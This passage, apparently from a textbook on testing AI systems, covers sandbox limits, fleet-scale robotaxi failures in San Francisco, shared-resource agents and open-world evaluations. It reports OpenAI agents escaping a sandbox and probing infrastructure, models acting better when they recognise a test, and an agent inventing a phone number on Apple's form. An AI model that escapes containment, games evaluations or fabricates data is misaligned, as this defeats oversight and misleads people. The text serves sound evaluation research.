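If developers rely on permissions in deployment, those permissions are also part of the system under test. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, so the July tests provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT would try this. But the new measurement also comes from an evaluation, and a model might behave better there because it recognises the test.

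According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what they were willing to do. A model that stays in its sandbox only because it can't get out may behave badly if given wider permissions, and a test that records only whether it escaped won't reveal this. Testers can look for attempts as well as successes, for example by giving the agent a harmless imitation of a forbidden system to see whether it tries to get in.

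Isolation may also make a test easier to recognise. Real coding agents usually have working network connections, live services and colleagues who reply, so the absence of these can suggest to an agent that it is being tested. Simulated tools can imitate some of them without giving the agent outside access, but Ahlqvist and colleagues found that models could still spot most simulations. If the deployed agent will have internet access, a test in a sealed sandbox also leaves out much of what it will encounter online, and testers have to decide whether to let it work on real systems under supervision.

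## Feedback, scale and testing in the real environment

A short test of one system, whether in a sandbox or on a live network, misses effects that appear only over time or through interaction with other people or other copies of the system. People change their habits once a system is in use. The system's actions change the inputs it receives later. Copies of the same system can all fail at once, or compete for shared resources.

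Police officers in Austin, Texas, have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi to make it call the company's support staff, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Officers picked up this habit by dealing with stuck cars, so testers could hardly have included it in their tests before the service began.

A system can also change its own inputs. Suppose a customer-service agent gives a refund to anyone who threatens to leave, and 2% of customers in a test make that threat. If customers tell one another that this works, the share might grow to 10%. The agent would still respond to each message as it did in the test, but it would give refunds five times as often. Testers could reweight the test results to match the new mix of customers, but only after release, because the agent caused the change.

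### Copies that share a service

The following example and its figures are invented. When a robotaxi reaches a traffic light that has lost power, it sometimes stops and waits for a remote operator to confirm that it may go. During a power cut, each car needs this confirmation once for every 20 minutes it spends driving. An operator takes one minute to respond, and the company has 20 operators on duty. A tester who tries one car finds that it never crosses wrongly and never waits longer than a minute.

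With 100 cars, the operators get about five requests a minute and could answer 20. With 800 cars, they would get about 38 a minute if every car had a prompt answer, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't send new requests, and the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting. The other 400 then send 400 / 20 = 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. Each stop lasts 400 / 20 = 20 minutes. Ignoring chance bunching of requests, the averages are:

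| Cars in the power cut | Requests answered per minute | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5 | 1 minute |
| 400 | 19 | 19 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,200 | 20 | 800 | 40 minutes |

Beyond about 420 cars, each car the company adds leaves one more car stopped in the road. Each car behaves as the single car did in the test, so a million more trials with one car wouldn't reveal the problem. Even a trial with 400 cars would give little warning. But the testers could have predicted the queue from the single-car test by multiplying the car's request rate by the size of the fleet and comparing the result with the rate the operators can handle.

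The real outcome could be worse than the table suggests, because standing cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

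Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some signals were dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

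A test that ended at 4 p.m. would therefore have suggested that the fleet could cope with a power cut. The sun set at about the time the requests rose, and the darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret, though Waymo doesn't give this as a cause in its filing. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out. Not all the stops were at dark signals, so the figure can't be used as a failure rate for crossing them. Waymo lists congestion among the other causes, and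 its own cars contributed to that congestion.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But the rest affected people who had never chosen to use a robotaxi. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The company's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

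At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, before allowing for shifts. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't reconstruct the queue.

Lost phone connections may also have played a part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered both this possibility and a poor system for sorting requests once they exceed capacity. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Waymo's explanation that there were too many requests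 fits the quiet first hours well, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The distinction matters for fixing the fault, but validation has to cover both. If a car depends on remote staff to cross a junction, the staff and the procedure for handling their queue are part of the system under test, just as an agent's tools are.

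### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can react sooner. At the hearing, its representatives described better staffing for major incidents and a system for prioritizing problems, but they couldn't say how many extra people the company had hired.

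In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's product director said that in a regionwide outage the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This reduces the number of requests entering the queue. In the invented fleet of 800 cars, halving the request rate would help about as much as doubling the number of operators. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so it needs evidence that its cars cross safely without them. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, but even if every one had been unaided, independent and safe, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate of unsafe crossings below about 1 in 2,300.

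The next large failure had a different trigger, so an update for dark traffic lights could hardly have prevented it. On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in San Francisco for a fireworks display, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that some of the cars ran out of charge in the jam and made it worse.

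In both incidents, many cars in one area met conditions they couldn't handle at the same time. To prevent a third, testers should therefore vary how many cars are in trouble at once, as well as what causes the trouble. Koopman says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and phone networks and block roads at the same time.

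Waymo points out that its service has coped with other large events, including World Cup matches, and says its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the city's complaint, because a crash rate doesn't measure how often a stationary car blocks an ambulance.

### Language-model agents that share a resource

Copies of a language model may compete for computing power, a supplier's stock or a website's capacity. The 2026 paper *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* provides a simple model of this, in which N agents each decide at every step whether to request one unit of a resource. The system is overloaded if their total requests exceed the capacity C.

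Suppose 100 agents share a system that can handle 20 requests per step, and each agent makes a request in 10% of steps. If they decide independently, they overload the system in fewer than one step in a thousand. If they are copies that all respond to the same signal, they all make requests at once and overload it in 10% of steps. The average demand is ten requests per step in both cases, and a test of one agent would give the same result for both.

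Mixing different models can reduce overload or make it worse, depending on how scarce the resource is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) tested competing language-model agents, varying the mix of models, whether each agent learned from experience, whether the agents formed groups, and how scarce the resource was. When the resource was scarce, a wider mix of models and individual learning both increased overload, while forming groups reduced it. When it was plentiful, a wider mix and individual learning brought overload close to zero, while forming groups made it slightly worse. A company that tested its agents only with plenty of the resource could therefore choose a design that fails in a shortage.

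Some shared resources also run down over time. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents act as households that have surplus electricity by day and need it at night. They draw on a common reserve, so whatever one takes is unavailable to the others. A test lasting one evening could miss a shortage that takes a week to develop.

Testers may not have to try every population of agents if rules outside the agents prevent the harm. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement. A central ledger there checks every attempted action against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. They replaced the settlement's five rule-based workers with agents run by a language model. The new agents behaved very differently, but the ledger never accepted the same work twice, and none of the new agents' 2,581 claims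 to have finished a job was false.

Other experiments in the settlement showed that such rules don't guarantee good performance. When the rule-based workers trusted false information, the ledger rejected roughly 900 of their actions in each run. The experiment also used one invented world, with three runs per condition, and no agent looked for a way around the rules. OpenAI's agents did find one in July 2026. Still, a firm limit on how many robotaxis may enter a blacked-out area would be easier to test than the behaviour of every possible fleet.

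### The case for testing in the real environment

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that capable agents now need tests in the real world, because sandboxed benchmarks can both overstate and understate what an agent can do. Benchmarks can overstate it because a task defined precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained for, and because they leave out the complications of real work. They can understate it because an agent may fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or too small a budget.

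Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend *open-world evaluations*, in which researchers give an agent a long, realistic task, often on live services, and study its actions in detail instead of calculating a score over hundreds of tasks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, but must record when and why they did. The aim is to learn what agents can do under favourable conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common. Kapoor and colleagues want these tests to complement benchmarks. They also say that building an elaborate sandbox can take more effort than using the real environment.

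In the first experiment, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had its own virtual computer, email account and developer account. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People had to step in five times. Only one intervention was avoidable, and it happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. The other four were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step and a software crash. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision about it. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check and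 cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

More worryingly, the researchers found in the agent's logs that it had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed this, along with the app's faults, which included a sound switch that did nothing.

The invented number also shows that a test on a live service can be artificial. The researchers had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which they suspect encouraged it to invent the number. As they argue, telling the agent this does not weaken a test of whether it can publish an app. But it makes the run weaker evidence of how honestly a deployed agent would fill in the form.

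### Few runs and real bystanders

Kapoor and colleagues concede that other teams would find such experiments hard to reproduce, partly because the internet keeps changing. With only a few runs, chance can affect the results more than the choice of agent does, so the results can't reliably rank models. They also acknowledge that their log analysis may have missed things, and that one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. A single success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. At $1,000 each, 300 runs would cost $300,000 and put 300 test apps in Apple's review queue.

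That queue matters because Apple's reviewers didn't volunteer for the experiment. The researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submission, partly to avoid burdening the reviewers. They checked the agent's progress daily, kept the final release under human control, and told Apple about their findings four weeks before publishing them. Even so, they discovered the phone number only afterwards. The number was reserved for fiction, but an agent could just as easily invent one that belongs to someone. In AI Village, a long-running public experiment with groups of agents, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time.

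Isolating a test protects outsiders from the system's mistakes, but it also removes the reviewers, strangers and unreliable services that make a live test informative.

### Widening the environment in stages

Developers can reduce this conflict by adding the real environment a little at a time. In *shadow operation*, the system receives live inputs and the developers record what it would have done, while a human driver or the existing software stays in control. This exposes the system to the real mix of conditions, including some that nobody thought to list, at almost no risk to outsiders. But the system's decisions have no effect, so shadow operation, like tests on recorded drives, can't show how the environment would respond to them. Similarly, in OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes replies to real conversations, but no user sees those replies.

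A limited release puts the system in control, but with few copies, restricted tasks or a small area. It tests the effects of the system's own actions and the reactions of real people, but not the effects of scale. The invented fleet worked well with 400 cars and failed with 800, so before each expansion its developers would have to measure how much each car uses every shared service, then calculate the demand if every car in the larger fleet needed help at once.

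Monitoring after release lets the company observe the system for longer, so it can detect rare events and gradual changes in people's habits. It has to cover shared services as well as individual cars. In San Francisco, the length of the queue for remote help would have been a better warning than the behaviour of any single car. Monitoring is useful only if the company can act on it quickly, which is harder once hundreds of cars are stopped in traffic.

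Finally, developers need a rule, set in advance, for when to widen the release and when to narrow it again. Suppose 100 cars each make 20 trips a day for 30 days without a serious failure. For these 60,000 trips, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars would make 20,000 trips a day, so at that limit it could still have one serious failure every day. If the company can accept at most one a week, it should expand only to about 140 cars, then collect more trips before expanding again. This arithmetic assumes that failures happen independently, so it doesn't cover a power cut that stops the whole fleet.

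California's robotaxi services have grown in roughly this way. The state has separate permissions for cars with and without a human driver, and for pilot and deployment programmes. The CPUC issued the first permits for driverless passenger service in 2021. Until late 2022, the companies reported an average of fewer than 10,000 driverless passenger miles per quarter. This rose to over 138,000 in the next quarter and over two million in the quarter ending in May 2024. When the power failed in 2025, Waymo was still using its early deployment procedure for confirming dark signals.

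The CPUC also requires a 30-day attestation from new operators, so that a fleet gains experience on California's roads before it carries passengers. In January 2026 it asked whether companies should submit a new attestation when they change their operating conditions, for example by adding freeways. Waymo opposed this, arguing that its cars' experience was already established, but experience on city streets is weak evidence of how they will perform on freeways.

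California later barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in one of them, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update. It's unclear whether a new attestation would have helped, because thirty more days of driving might not have included a police roadblock. But because the permission was limited by type of road, regulators could withdraw part of it without closing the whole service.

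CPUC staff asked for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions before deciding on another request from Waymo in 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Asking for this information is a step towards assessing the fleet as a whole as well as the individual car.

For language models, the nearest equivalent that Kapoor and colleagues describe is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop. Researchers had already tested agents on simulated retail tasks, and the shop added real customers, stock and money. In a second phase, Claude made a weekly profit and no longer had the problems of the first phase, but customers could still talk it into giving away stock. The simulated customers in τ-bench tend to be polite and cooperative, so they would probably not have tried this. An office shop is a fairly cheap place to find such weaknesses because the losses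 are small.

Andon Labs has since given an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. This adds rent and customers from the general public, but the test still covers only one shop. If a thousand shops used copies of the same agent, a customer who found a way to get free goods from one could tell others how to do the same at all the rest.

Even a release in careful stages puts some risk on people who never agreed to it. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development of automated vehicles. At the March hearing, the union official Kristin Hardy, whose daughter's dog had to be put down after a Waymo hit it, said that companies should never test safety on real people. No stage of a release on public roads can fully satisfy that demand, but developers can first test as much as possible in simulation and shadow operation,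 and agree with the emergency services on how to stop the cars.
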